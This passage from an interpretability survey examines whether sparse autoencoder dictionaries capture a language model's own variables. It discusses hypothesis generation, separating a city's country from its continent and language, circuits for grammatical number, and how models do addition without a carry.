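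Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) are the strongest advocates of the claim that dictionaries capture what human labels miss. Their paper *Position*, from the machine-learning conference ICML, divides the uses of SAEs by whether the researcher starts with a concept or ends with one. In probing, steering and unlearning, the concept is an input. A researcher might test whether a text mentions dogs, try to make a model less sycophantic, or try to remove its knowledge of a chosen subject. SAEs have done poorly on these tasks, but better where the concept is an output, as when a researcher asks which features of a headline attract readers.

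Localization belongs with the tasks where SAEs struggle, since its variables are fixed before any method runs. The distinction therefore fits the pattern of scores. But it doesn't establish bias, because the reasons Peng and colleagues give for the poor results would hold even if the model used exactly the concepts that people have named. In probing, they say, a dictionary's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a classifier has less information to use. In steering, SAEs are compared with prompting, which works well because developers train language models to follow instructions.

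Their first example of success is a method for generating hypotheses. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) start with a set of texts and an outcome for each, such as headlines and how many readers clicked on them. An existing OpenAI model turns each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarizes it. They train an SAE on these embeddings without using the outcomes, then select the latents that best predict the outcome. A language model describes each latent from texts that activate it, and each description becomes a hypothesis. For example, headlines that mention surprise or shock may get more clicks, and those with a question for the reader may get fewer.

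A short theorem explains why describing a predictive latent should give a predictive hypothesis. Let $Z$ be 1 when the latent is active and 0 otherwise, let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when a text fits the description, and let $Y$ be the outcome, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The separation $S(Z)$ is the difference between the average outcome with the latent active and the average outcome without it, ignoring the sign, and $S(\hat{Z})$ is the same quantity for the description. Then

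$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\ \Pr[Z=0])}$$

Here, precision is how often the latent is active when the description fits, and recall is how often the description fits when the latent is active. Suppose both are at least 95%, the latent and the description are each absent from 90% of the texts, and the latent separates outcomes by 0.30. The right side is 0.05 divided by 0.9, or about 0.06, so the description must separate outcomes by at least 0.24.

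On three real datasets (headlines, US congressional speeches and restaurant reviews), 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of the three rival methods. This is good evidence that dictionaries help people find patterns they hadn't thought to look for.

The result is poor evidence about what a model computes with. The theorem relates a latent, a description and an outcome, but has no term for the model's output. The clicks came from human readers, so if surprising headlines attract readers, the hypothesis is true even if that latent has no effect on what the embedding model does. Peng and colleagues point out that once researchers have a concept, they can label the texts for it directly, without the activations. That makes the hypotheses easy to check, but it also shows that the result is about the texts.

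Their other main example does concern a model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a close relative of SAEs to study a language model as it wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and second in "rabbit". Right after the first line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line. Lindsey and colleagues then confirmed this with interventions. Few researchers would have put a variable for the planned rhyme into a causal model beforehand, so this example supports the argument better than the headlines do.

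Even here, the concept has a plain English description. Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean that the researcher can't say in advance which concept will answer the question. The concept itself may be very familiar, as surprise is. Their claim is therefore weaker than the claim about machine concepts that have no human words. A dictionary could be excellent at finding unknowns in their sense without containing any concept new to people.

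Peng and colleagues consider two objections to their position. Some researchers think that the most important problems involve known concepts, such as steering a model away from a particular behavior, so success at discovery is no reason to put more work into SAEs. Peng and colleagues respond with a long list of open questions in which the concept is unknown, such as which hidden biases hiring tools have and which symptoms in medical notes predict patients' outcomes. Others may think that the division between known and unknown concepts explains too much. Peng and colleagues concede that SAEs may yet do well with known concepts too, citing the better steering results that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov got by choosing latents for their effects.

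Two other papers give reasons to doubt that training without labels is enough to reveal what a model uses. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, studied image models and stress that many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well. Small changes to the sparsity setting, dictionary size or random starting point can produce very different latents with a similar reconstruction error. Those dictionaries can't all be the list of the model's own variables, and we can't use reconstruction error to choose between them.

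Rocchi and colleagues propose using human concepts as a partial reference. They think a good dictionary should be able to rebuild the directions of human-labeled concepts from a few of its latents, and that researchers shouldn't penalize it for having other latents. If a dictionary matches no recognizable concept, researchers have reason to doubt all of it. This is a sensible compromise for localization too. A low score on one variable is weak evidence against a dictionary, but low scores on every variable that people have good reason to expect would be hard to explain by a difference in concepts.

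*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* gives another reason to doubt that the benchmarks are biased. The paper derives the training objective of an SAE from a topic model, a statistical method that treats each text as a mixture of a few themes. It concludes that latents are components of a theme and not directions for steering. If so, latents mostly represent what a text is about. They would then be good for generating hypotheses but weak in interchange interventions even if the benchmark were unbiased, and this is roughly the pattern in the results.

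### Four meanings of "the model's own variables"

People who say that a dictionary captures a model's own variables may mean quite different things by it.

In causal work, a variable belongs to the model if later computation depends on it. Changing the variable while holding the rest of the activation fixed should then change what later layers do. Interchange interventions test for this, but only for variables that a researcher has already specified.

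An SAE is trained to find the sparsest description of the activations. Researchers hope that models store information as sums of a few items from a long list, so that the sparsest description is also the one that later layers depend on. Training doesn't test this, because the loss doesn't measure how the rest of the network responds.

A third candidate is the set of neurons, which no one has to discover. Neurons are a natural choice in some parts of a network, where a nonlinear function is applied to each one separately. They are a weaker choice in the residual stream, where most of the benchmark's tests take place. One could in principle rotate the stream's axes, adjust all the weights connected to it to compensate, and get a network with different neurons and the same outputs. Neurons scored higher than latents on most of the benchmark, but that doesn't show that each neuron is a variable,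 because DBM usually selects from many neurons and swaps the selected ones as a group.

Finally, "the model's own" can mean "without a human name". Whether a variable has a name depends on people's vocabulary, not on the model's mechanism. A model may depend on which country a city is in, and that variable is then both human and the model's own. A dictionary can also contain latents that nobody can interpret and that have no effect on the output, so difficulty in naming a latent is not evidence that the model uses it.

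### One sentence, several descriptions

These meanings differ in the following example. GPT-2 Small can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, and John, whose name appears twice, is the subject. In an earlier study, Wang and colleagues worked out how the model does this. Some attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens, detect the repeated name and its position. Others, called name movers, then avoid the repeated name and copy the remaining one to the end of the sentence.

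Makelov and colleagues describe each sentence by three attributes: the indirect object's name, the subject's name and the order in which the two names first appear. They call the order ABB if the indirect object comes first, as in the example, and BAB if the subject does. For each value of each attribute, they take the average activation over sentences with that value and subtract the overall average. If $a$ is the indirect object and $b$ the subject, the activation, measured from the overall average, is then approximately

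$$\mathbf{io}_a + \mathbf{s}_b + \mathbf{pos}_{ABB}$$

Makelov and colleagues also tried a description that combines names with positions. It has one vector for "Mary is the indirect object, order ABB" and another for "Mary is the indirect object, order BAB", and likewise for subjects. This second description can always reproduce the first by adding half of the position vector to each name:

$$\mathbf{io}_{a,ABB} = \mathbf{io}_a + \tfrac12\mathbf{pos}_{ABB}, \qquad \mathbf{s}_{b,ABB} = \mathbf{s}_b + \tfrac12\mathbf{pos}_{ABB}$$

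The two halves add up to one whole:

$$\mathbf{io}_{a,ABB} + \mathbf{s}_{b,ABB} = \mathbf{io}_a + \mathbf{s}_b + \mathbf{pos}_{ABB}$$

The same works for BAB. The reverse isn't true in general, because name-position pairs allow the order to affect the activation differently for each name. When Makelov and colleagues fitted both descriptions to GPT-2's activations, the reconstructions were almost identical. The vectors $\mathbf{io}_{a,ABB} - \mathbf{io}_{a,BAB}$ also pointed in much the same direction as $\mathbf{pos}_{ABB} - \mathbf{pos}_{BAB}$, as the algebra implies if the pairs only reproduce the three separate attributes.

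Some reasonable descriptions don't fit. Makelov and colleagues tried one that seems at least as natural, which adds up three vectors, one each for the first, second and third names in the sentence. It approximated the model's behavior badly. They don't say why. One possible reason is that this description can represent who the subject and the indirect object are, but not their order. If the sentence starts with "Mary and John", changing the third name from Mary to John changes the order from BAB to ABB. If it starts with "John and Mary", the same change takes the order from ABB to BAB. The part of the activation that represents order therefore has to move in opposite directions in the two cases. But when each name adds its own vector, the activation changes by the same amount in both, namely the vector for "third name is John" minus the vector for "third name is Mary".

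Several descriptions can fit the same activations, though some plausible ones don't. Which of the fitting descriptions is the model's own depends on what "the model's own" means.

If a model's own variables are the ones its later computation depends on, the three separate attributes (subject, indirect object and position) have the better claim. Makelov and colleagues studied one name mover head. A head computes its attention to an earlier token by multiplying a vector from the current token with a vector from the earlier one. When they wrote both vectors as sums over the three attributes, the product split into contributions from pairs of attributes. Most of these were close to zero, and the exceptions were the three that paired an attribute with itself. They conclude that this head in effect tells the two names apart by position alone. They chose the attributes before doing the calculation,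 so it couldn't have revealed a variable they had left out, but position does affect this head separately from the names.

If the model's own description is the sparsest one, the name-position pairs do better. Each sentence needs only two of them, compared with three separate attributes. The pairs also cost less under the penalty that SAE training uses. When every direction has length 1, a latent's value equals the length of the vector that it contributes, and the penalty is proportional to the sum of these lengths. By the triangle inequality,

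$$\lVert\mathbf{io}_a+\tfrac12\mathbf{pos}\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{s}_b+\tfrac12\mathbf{pos}\rVert \le \lVert\mathbf{io}_a\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{s}_b\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{pos}\rVert$$

If the three vectors on the right have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the sparsity penalty is 3 for the separate attributes, about 2.24 for the pairs, and only 1.73 for a dictionary with one latent for each complete combination of names and order. Makelov and colleagues regard that last dictionary as the worst case, because changing one attribute means replacing everything. It would also need about 93,000 latents for the 216 names in their data, compared with 864 for the pairs and 434 for the separate attributes. The limited size of the dictionary prevents this outcome, rather than any tendency of training to favor variables that the model uses. Uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries exist,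 but they need extra assumptions about the data.

In the SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained, the latents mostly seemed to represent small, overlapping sets of names, so that several latents together identified one person. The model may use some of these sets in its computation. One latent was active when the indirect object's name began with "E". On ordinary web text, it was active just before words beginning with "E", and its direction raised the probability of such words. This is modest evidence for the bias argument because the latent has a plausible role that the researchers hadn't listed, though Makelov and colleagues present it as anecdotal.

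The same sentences show when a mismatch lowers the score. Take a base sentence in which Mary is the indirect object, John is the subject and the order is ABB. In the second sentence, the indirect object is Anna, the subject is Tom and the order is BAB. The test is to change the order and leave the names alone. If the dictionary consists of name-position pairs, swapping all its latents changes the activation by

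$$(\mathbf{io}_{Anna}-\mathbf{io}_{Mary}) + (\mathbf{s}_{Tom}-\mathbf{s}_{John}) + (\mathbf{pos}_{BAB}-\mathbf{pos}_{ABB})$$

Only the last bracket is wanted. Selecting fewer latents doesn't help, because every latent that brings in the new order also brings in Anna or Tom. DAS could train a direction for the order alone and pass. The dictionary would fail even though it rebuilds the activation perfectly. (It would pass if both sentences were about Mary and John in the same roles, since the first two brackets would then be zero. The penalty depends on the choice of sentence pairs.)

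Mueller and colleagues published no dictionary scores for indirect objects, so this calculation doesn't explain any of their numbers. It does show that the score can penalize an accurate description. The penalty is fair if later computation responds to the order separately from the names, as it seems to in that name mover head, because the dictionary has then divided the activation in the wrong places. The benchmark would be biased only if later layers responded to the pairs.

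Other mismatches don't matter, because DBM can select several narrow latents together. If a dictionary had separate latents for each country and for each language, DBM could change the country by selecting all the country latents. But if it had one latent for each city, containing everything about that city, no selection could change a city's country from France to Japan while keeping its language French.

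## Are country and grammatical number variables that the model itself uses?

A dictionary that mixes a city's country with its language is wrong only if the language model represents the two separately, and the model may have little need to. A city's country nearly always determines its continent and often its language, so a model that represents Paris as a French city already has most of the information it needs to answer questions about all three.

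There is much stronger evidence that models use grammatical number as a separate variable than that they use country as one. Number has two values in English, singular ("key") and plural ("keys"), and a model needs it whenever it chooses between "is" and "are".

### How a model might store facts about a city

A model could represent country, continent and language as separate variables, as in the benchmarks' causal model. It could work out the country first, then derive the continent and the language from it in later layers. It could also store everything about a city in a single representation and extract whichever fact is needed to complete the prompt.

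Suppose a method finds the part of the activation that represents the country and replaces its value for Paris with its value for Tokyo. If the model stores country, continent and language separately, its answers for Paris become Japan, Europe and French. If later layers derive the continent and language from the country, the answers become Japan, Asia and Japanese. If the model stores the three facts only as a bundle, no part represents the country alone, and any swap that brings in Japan is likely to bring in Asia and Japanese too.

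Huang et al. and Mueller et al. score methods only against the causal model with separate entries, so "Asia" always counts as an error. But in a model that derives the continent from the country, "Asia" would be the correct result of changing the country. Huang et al. contrast their focus on separation with two knowledge-editing benchmarks, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, which deal with facts that follow from one another. Someone who edits a model to place Paris in Japan would usually want it to place Paris in Asia too.

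The researchers chose these attributes partly because they are related. Country implies continent, but not the reverse. Time zone helps to predict country without implying it. Latitude and longitude are only weakly related, but both have numbers as answers.

### Cities and verbs

The scores Huang and colleagues published for Llama2-7B give some idea of how far a method can separate the attributes. The table lists the Cause score (how often the target answer changes as intended), then the Iso score (how often the other answers stay the same), both in percent. None of the test cities or verbs appeared in the training data. A method that swapped nothing would score about 0 on Cause and 100 on Iso.

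| Attribute | SAE latents | DAS | Multi-task DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city's continent | 15 / 83 | 86 / 67 | 69 / 92 |
| A city's country | 70 / 40 | 84 / 30 | 66 / 83 |
| A city's language | 5 / 92 | 74 / 36 | 52 / 86 |
| A verb's past tense | 87 / 15 | 92 / 12 | 1 / 88 |
| A verb's third-person form | 82 / 14 | 86 / 14 | 3 / 85 |

The original DAS changes the country on 84% of questions (Cause) but preserves the other answers on only 30% (Iso). Multi-task DAS, which adds training for isolation, has a somewhat lower Cause score and a much higher Iso score. Its mean score on country is 74, against 57 for the original DAS and 55 for the dictionary, so most of the supervised advantage on this attribute comes from training for isolation. Intervening on the latents for language changes almost nothing, but a classifier selected those latents for their correlation with the attribute, and the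 selection may have been poor.

The verbs serve as a control. RAVEL has 986 verbs, each with its own past tense, so the past tense of a verb identifies the verb. A model must identify the verb "write" to produce either "wrote" or "writes", so it would be strange if it had a separate variable for each form. Multi-task DAS finds no such variable. The original DAS swaps the whole verb. When training also rewards isolation, the learned swap has almost no effect on new verbs, and with familiar verbs in new prompts it changes the past tense on 17% of questions.

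This matters for country because it shows that the training doesn't always produce the separation researchers ask for. On cities, it produced at least a partial separation, which carried over to new cities. We can't tell from these scores whether DAS can sometimes create a separation that the model doesn't normally use.

Among city attributes, multi-task DAS could separate language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. The last two pairs were hard for all five supervised methods, despite their different training objectives, so the cause probably lies in the model or the data rather than in any one method. The data may be part of the cause because learning which directions carry country and not language requires pairs of cities like Madrid and Mexico City, which share a language but not a country. Such pairs are a minority.

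Huang and colleagues may be demanding a separation that the model lacks. They reply that a method must be faithful to the model's structure to succeed, and that among faithful methods we can prefer the one that separates more. This is a reasonable rule for ranking methods. If a swap makes the model give Japan as the country, Europe as the continent and French as the language for a city the method has never seen, the later layers must be getting the continent from something outside the swapped part. But this doesn't show that the model keeps these facts separate on ordinary text, where no city is in both Japan and Europe. We also can't tell from scores of 66 and 83 whether the remaining errors come from the method or from parts of the activation that serve several attributes.

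They add that a failure to separate two attributes would tell us something about how the model organizes its knowledge. A leaderboard loses that information because it records the failure only as a lower score. If the model does mix country with language, though, the mixing limits every faithful method equally, so it wouldn't by itself explain why DAS beats the latents.

### Early and late layers

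Country becomes easier to isolate in deeper layers of Llama2-7B. The Iso score of the multi-task subspace for country rises from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16. Huang and colleagues describe this as a gradual separation of the attributes.

The same rise would appear if later layers derived the continent and the language from the country. Swapping the country at layer 8 would then also change the continent, because later layers would derive it from the new country. By layer 16, the activation would already contain "Europe", so changing the country would no longer alter it. With the original DAS, swapping the subspace for any city attribute also tended to change the continent and the time zone, which fits this explanation. However, the data include only six continents, and most time-zone names begin with one, so even a rough signal for the region might change both answers.

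Researchers could test the idea by adding arrows from country to continent and language in the causal model and scoring early swaps against it. If the early swaps that fail under the current causal model consistently gave "Asia" and "Japanese", that would be evidence of a chain of inference. Random or garbled answers would suggest that the method is poor.

### Country and continent in GPT-2

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) ran an earlier, simpler version of the test in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They used only country and continent, and only the 40 single-token cities that GPT-2 Small knew well enough. DBM selected either neurons or latents from four public dictionaries. DAS averaged about 95% in the first seven layers, and neurons averaged about 70%. One dictionary, from OpenAI, matched the neurons, and the other three did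 worse.

The detailed scores suggest that 70% represents no separation at all. At layer 1, the mask for country swapped 89% of the neurons. With this mask, 96% of the answers about country were right, but only 46% of the answers about continent, which should have stayed the same. The mask for continent swapped just 12% of the neurons, and with it 97% of the country answers and 48% of the continent answers were right. Swapping every neuron in the first case and none in the second would give about the same scores if slightly under half of the pairs were on the same continent. The OpenAI dictionary's scores have the same pattern.

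Poor reconstruction explains some of the other dictionaries' failures. At layer 1, replacing the activation with one dictionary's reconstruction, without any swap, left GPT-2 with about half of its knowledge of the cities. The dictionary's low score at that layer is therefore weak evidence about whether its latents separate country from continent.

DAS separated the two attributes. When it targeted the country at layer 1, it scored 93% on continent questions and 94% on country questions. But Chaudhary and Geiger split the pairs of cities at random, so the same 40 cities appear in both training and testing. The separation might not extend to other cities.

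These results suggest that models use a city's country and can represent its continent separately. But no method has cleanly separated country from language in Llama2-7B, and for now that separation looks like something the benchmark imposes.

### Number as a single direction

The main benchmark for grammatical number is *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024). It has 29 tasks on English grammar and tests the Pythia models, an open family, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One task pairs "The author near the senators", which needs "is", with "The authors near the senators", which needs "are". The second noun is the same in both, so a model can't get both verbs right just by matching the nearest noun.

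Each method supplies one direction, and the code swaps the activation along it from the second sentence $s$ into the base sentence $b$. If $p$ gives the model's probabilities before the swap and $p^*$ those after it, the score is the average of

$$\log\left(\frac{p(\text{is}\mid b)}{p(\text{are}\mid b)}\cdot\frac{p^*(\text{are}\mid b,s)}{p^*(\text{is}\mid b,s)}\right)$$

for a singular base sentence. If "is" was four times as likely as "are" before the swap and "are" is four times as likely as "is" after it, the product is 16 and the score is about 2.8. A swap with no effect scores 0. Arora and colleagues take the best position in the sentence at each layer and average over layers. These are their scores for the one-billion-parameter Pythia:

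| Words between subject and verb | Whole activation | DAS | Probe | First principal component | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "behind the managers" | 4.91 | 5.81 | 4.78 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| "that hated the manager" | 5.51 | 6.62 | 5.23 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| "that the customers hated" | 4.44 | 5.30 | 4.75 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

The probe's scores are the most informative. The probe is trained on activations labeled "singular" or "plural", without using the model's output, yet swapping along its one direction has about the same effect as swapping the whole activation. Nearly everything at that position that affects the choice of verb form therefore seems to lie along that direction. This isn't true of every grammatical property. When the model chooses between "he" and "she" after a name like John or Jane, swapping along the probe's direction scores 2.43, while swapping the whole activation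 scores 3.85.

The first principal component has little effect, so number is not the main way these activations differ. This could be a problem for sparse dictionaries, which, like principal component analysis, learn by reconstructing activations. Capturing a property that contributes little to the total variation can improve the reconstruction only slightly, even if that property strongly affects the next word. Arora and colleagues didn't test any dictionaries, so this is a guess.

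CausalGym has no equivalent of the Iso score. It compares the probabilities of two verb forms, so a direction that carried other facts about the noun along with its number would not score lower. Arora and colleagues trained a separate direction for each task. They found strong effects for reflexive pronouns too ("the farmers embarrassed themselves"), but didn't check whether the direction that controls the verb also controls the pronoun.

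### From the subject to the verb

In a later study, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced number through the model and tested it on several kinds of sentence. They looked for the circuit behind agreement, the set of parts that together produce it. Such a circuit has to recognize the subject's number, carry it to the position before the verb, and favor the right verb form there.

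They worked with neurons inside the model's MLP blocks, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. To rank the neurons, they multiplied each one's activation by an estimate of how strongly it affects the preference for "is" or "are". They then tested the top-ranked neurons by intervention. If $G$ is the average log-ratio of the two verbs' probabilities, the sufficiency of a set of parts $C$ is

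$$\frac{G^{b}-G^{C\leftarrow s}}{G^{b}-G^{s}}$$

where $G^b$ and $G^s$ are the values on the base and second sentences, and $G^{C\leftarrow s}$ is the value on the base after swapping $C$. If $G$ is 3 on "The key to the cabinet" and −3 on "The keys to the cabinet", and a swap brings it from 3 to −2, the sufficiency is 5/6. A separate measure, necessity, is the share of the preference that disappears when the parts take their average values.

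In the one-billion-parameter Pythia, 18 neurons and one attention head make up the main pathway for subject-verb agreement, and the information passes through the head along one dimension. Yao and colleagues found this circuit using sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb. It also works on sentences with relative clauses, sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and real sentences from Wikipedia. We would expect this if the model computes the subject's number as such, but it is hard to explain if the model handles each noun or construction separately.

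The model learned agreement within the first 2% of training, when the circuit was diffuse and two attention heads carried the signal. Later, a third head took over and the circuit came to use fewer neurons, while the model's accuracy stayed high. The subject's number therefore describes what the model was doing throughout training, although the components that did it changed.

The researchers chose the variable by using sentence pairs that differ only in the subject's number, so the search couldn't have found a different quantity that also affects the verb. It could still have found a widely scattered circuit, as it did early in training. The final model's mistakes occur when the nearby noun has the opposite number from the subject, as in "the key to the cabinets", so the variable may include a little of that noun's number. With that qualification, the subject's number appears to be one of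 this model's own variables.

### Latents for "plural"

Dictionaries do contain latents that matter for agreement. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) built circuits from latents and found interpretable graphs for subject–verb agreement. According to Yao and colleagues, these circuits had fewer than 250 nodes, and later work found that circuits of MLP neurons can be just as small. Their method for ranking neurons comes from *RelP* (2025), which also compares circuits of latents with circuits of neurons. We can't infer from the node count how many latents jointly represent number, because a circuit needs nodes for every stage between the subject and the verb.

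Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on what the latents represent, in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They trained dictionaries on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and of Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. For each language and grammatical concept, they trained a probe on sentences and kept the 32 latents with the largest effect on its prediction. These sets of latents overlapped between languages by up to 50%, and overlapped more for concepts that many languages have, such as number. When they removed every latent that at least two languages shared, the probes' accuracy on Llama fell to 61%, close to chance.

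So some latents are more general than the English plural, and they also affect what the model writes. Brinkmann and colleagues set a single latent to a high value during translation, and this was often enough to change singular to plural or present to past, usually without changing other grammatical properties. For some concepts, one latent wasn't enough. The method also needed tuning for each concept and language, and the values were often far above those that occur naturally, so it is a weaker test than an interchange intervention.

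In other ways, the latents are narrower than number. A latent in a standard dictionary can't go below zero, so it is better suited to representing a single value, such as "plural", than a choice between two. Some of the latents that Brinkmann and colleagues show respond to plural nouns. Others combine number with another property. The sets for singular number and masculine gender share 40.6% of their latents, compared with an average of 13.9% for pairs of grammatical values. This overlap has a basis in French, where "il" is both masculine and singular, and changing either property changes the word. The probes also add up the activations of all the words in a sentence, so they can't distinguish a plural subject from a plural object, even though only the subject's number determines the verb's form.

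Even a latent for "plural noun" may not respond to every plural noun. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) studied absorption, in which a specific latent suppresses a more general one. For example, a latent for "tennis" should be active whenever the one for "tennis racket" is, but it can be inactive because the narrower latent already accounts for the image. They found that absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies in dictionaries trained on visual data. If the same thing happens in language models, a latent for the word "keys" could suppress the general plural latent on that word, and a latent for "Paris" could suppress the one for France.

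Grammatical number is broader than many of the latents, but this doesn't make it broader than the model's own variables. In Pythia, the number signal that reaches the verb is a single quantity, so a dictionary with separate latents for plural nouns, masculine singulars and particular words splits one of the model's variables into several.

The agreement tests would hardly reveal whether a latent represents a specific word, such as "keys", rather than grammatical number in general. Yao and colleagues always pair a noun with its own plural, so swapping a "keys" latent into a sentence about a key changes the number but not the topic. The city tests pair prompts about different cities, so a "Tokyo" latent brings in the language and continent along with the country. Equally narrow latents could therefore pass the number tests and fail the country tests. A fair comparison would require swapping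 number between different nouns, such as from "dogs" into "key", and checking that the rest of the sentence is still about a key.

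## Where have models been found to compute with other variables?

Grammatical number is a variable that researchers named and that a model turned out to use. The carried 1 in addition may be the opposite case, a variable that researchers named and that models do without. Here are the scores that Mueller and colleagues published for it, again as the average over layers with the best layer in brackets:

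| Model | Whole activation | Neurons (DBM) | Principal components (DBM) | SAE latents (DBM) | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 29 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 31 (35) |
| Llama-3.1 | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |

Half of the test pairs are random, and about half of those need no change in the answer. The remaining test pairs always need a change, so a swap that does nothing should score about 25%. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 results as being at chance and see only faint signs of success on Llama-3.1. Even a score of 65% could come from a method that had no effect on the random pairs and got four in five of the others right.

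They suggest that the difference between the models comes from how each one tokenizes numbers. Llama-3.1 treats "36" as one token, while Gemma-2 splits it into "3" and "6". Gemma-2 is also much worse at addition, getting 65% of sums right compared with 96% for Llama-3.1.

In Llama-3.1, DAS scores 16 points higher than the latents on the carry variable, which the model may not have. If the model has no carry variable, DAS can't have gained that lead by finding one, and this matters for the charge of bias.

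### 36 + 59 without a carry

People learn at school to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing the 5, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Three groups of researchers have studied how language models do such sums, and none of their explanations requires a separate carry.

Lindsey and colleagues, who found the planned rhyme, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but is trained to approximate the outputs of a model's MLP blocks. *Circuit Tracing* describes a "replacement model" in which the transcoder replaces those blocks, so that researchers can trace how one latent affects another.

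They found two parallel paths. On the rough path, latents for "add something near 57" and then for "something near 36 plus something near 60" lead to one for "the sum is near 92". On the exact path, a latent for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 leads to one for "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the only number ending in 5 that is within 5 of 92. The rough path can be off by several units without changing the answer, and it replaces the carry used in written addition.

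Interventions support the account. The latent for 6 plus 9 is also active in lists of academic references, where the model has to calculate the year from a journal's volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this latent with the one for 9 plus 9 in one reference, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. When they asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

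Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the activations for single numbers. They ran GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for repeating patterns with a Fourier transform. The activations repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They added a period of 100, partly because our number system is base 10, and a straight line for overall size. A number $a$ then has the coordinates

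$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

with one line and four circles, nine coordinates in all. They call this shape a generalized helix. To add two numbers on a circle, one adds their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock:

| Period of the circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, less full turns | What it says about the sum |
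|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or 95 plus some hundreds |

Adding 6 and 9 on the circle of period 10 goes past a full turn and ends at 5, so the extra turn is lost. The slow circle doesn't split numbers into tens and ones, so there is nothing to carry between them.

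To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation for the first number with a value computed from the fitted curve. At the best layer, this raised the model's raw score for the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 6.13 for nine principal components, and 3.09 for a polynomial curve. The helix's nine coordinates therefore keep most of what GPT-J uses to add. The helix does less well on other tasks. When GPT-J multiplies by 1.5, for instance, the increase is 5.16 with the helix and 6.65 with principal components, so the activations probably contain something about numbers that the curve leaves out.

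They could not show how the model adds the angles. The natural formula, $\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$, requires multiplying one number's coordinates by the other's, and they could not isolate that step.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked at single neurons instead. In Llama3-8B, they found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late MLP block are enough for most of the model's arithmetic. They plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers, and many plots show simple patterns. For example, one neuron is active in subtraction when the answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range.

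In this account, 36 + 59 activates several such neurons at once. Some might respond to sums in the nineties, some to sums that are multiples of 5, and some to an even first number. Each adds a little support for certain answers, and the model outputs 95 because it has the most support. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules are simple and apparently independent.

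They wrote a list of possible rules and automatically matched neurons to them. A neuron matched a rule if the inputs that most activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the inputs the rule covers. Of the top neurons, 91% matched a rule. Zeroing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on sums to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other sums by less.

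The rules that neurons follow don't seem to depend on whether an arithmetic problem is written in symbols, computer code or words. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared these three formats in three Llama models and found high agreement in the rules, though agreement was lowest for division.

### Do the accounts agree?

These accounts agree more than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 has a period of 10, so Nikankin and colleagues can list it under a rule about remainders, while Kantamneni and Tegmark can describe it as reading the circle of period 10. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the latent for "the sum ends in 5" represents the same property. Latents and neurons for a range of sums correspond roughly to the straight line and the circle with a long period. In all three accounts, the model combines the sum's approximate size with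 exact information about remainders.

Researchers disagree about whether these findings amount to an algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts the research into two opposing camps. Nikankin and colleagues regard the Fourier patterns as a partial view of a more complicated mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark believe that the models use a method they call the Clock algorithm, but allow that it may be one of several working together. They found weaker evidence for it in Llama-3.1 than in the other two models they studied. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) warns against speaking of "the" addition circuit.

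The dispute matters less for localization than it might seem, because a benchmark tests only which quantities the model uses, and "the sum ends in 5" could be one of them whichever view is right.

However, *Addition in Four Movements* cites work that found attention heads for carrying in a 7-billion-parameter model, and other work that separated column sums from carries in Llama models of a similar size. The three accounts show that a model can get most of its answers without a carry, but they don't prove that there is none.

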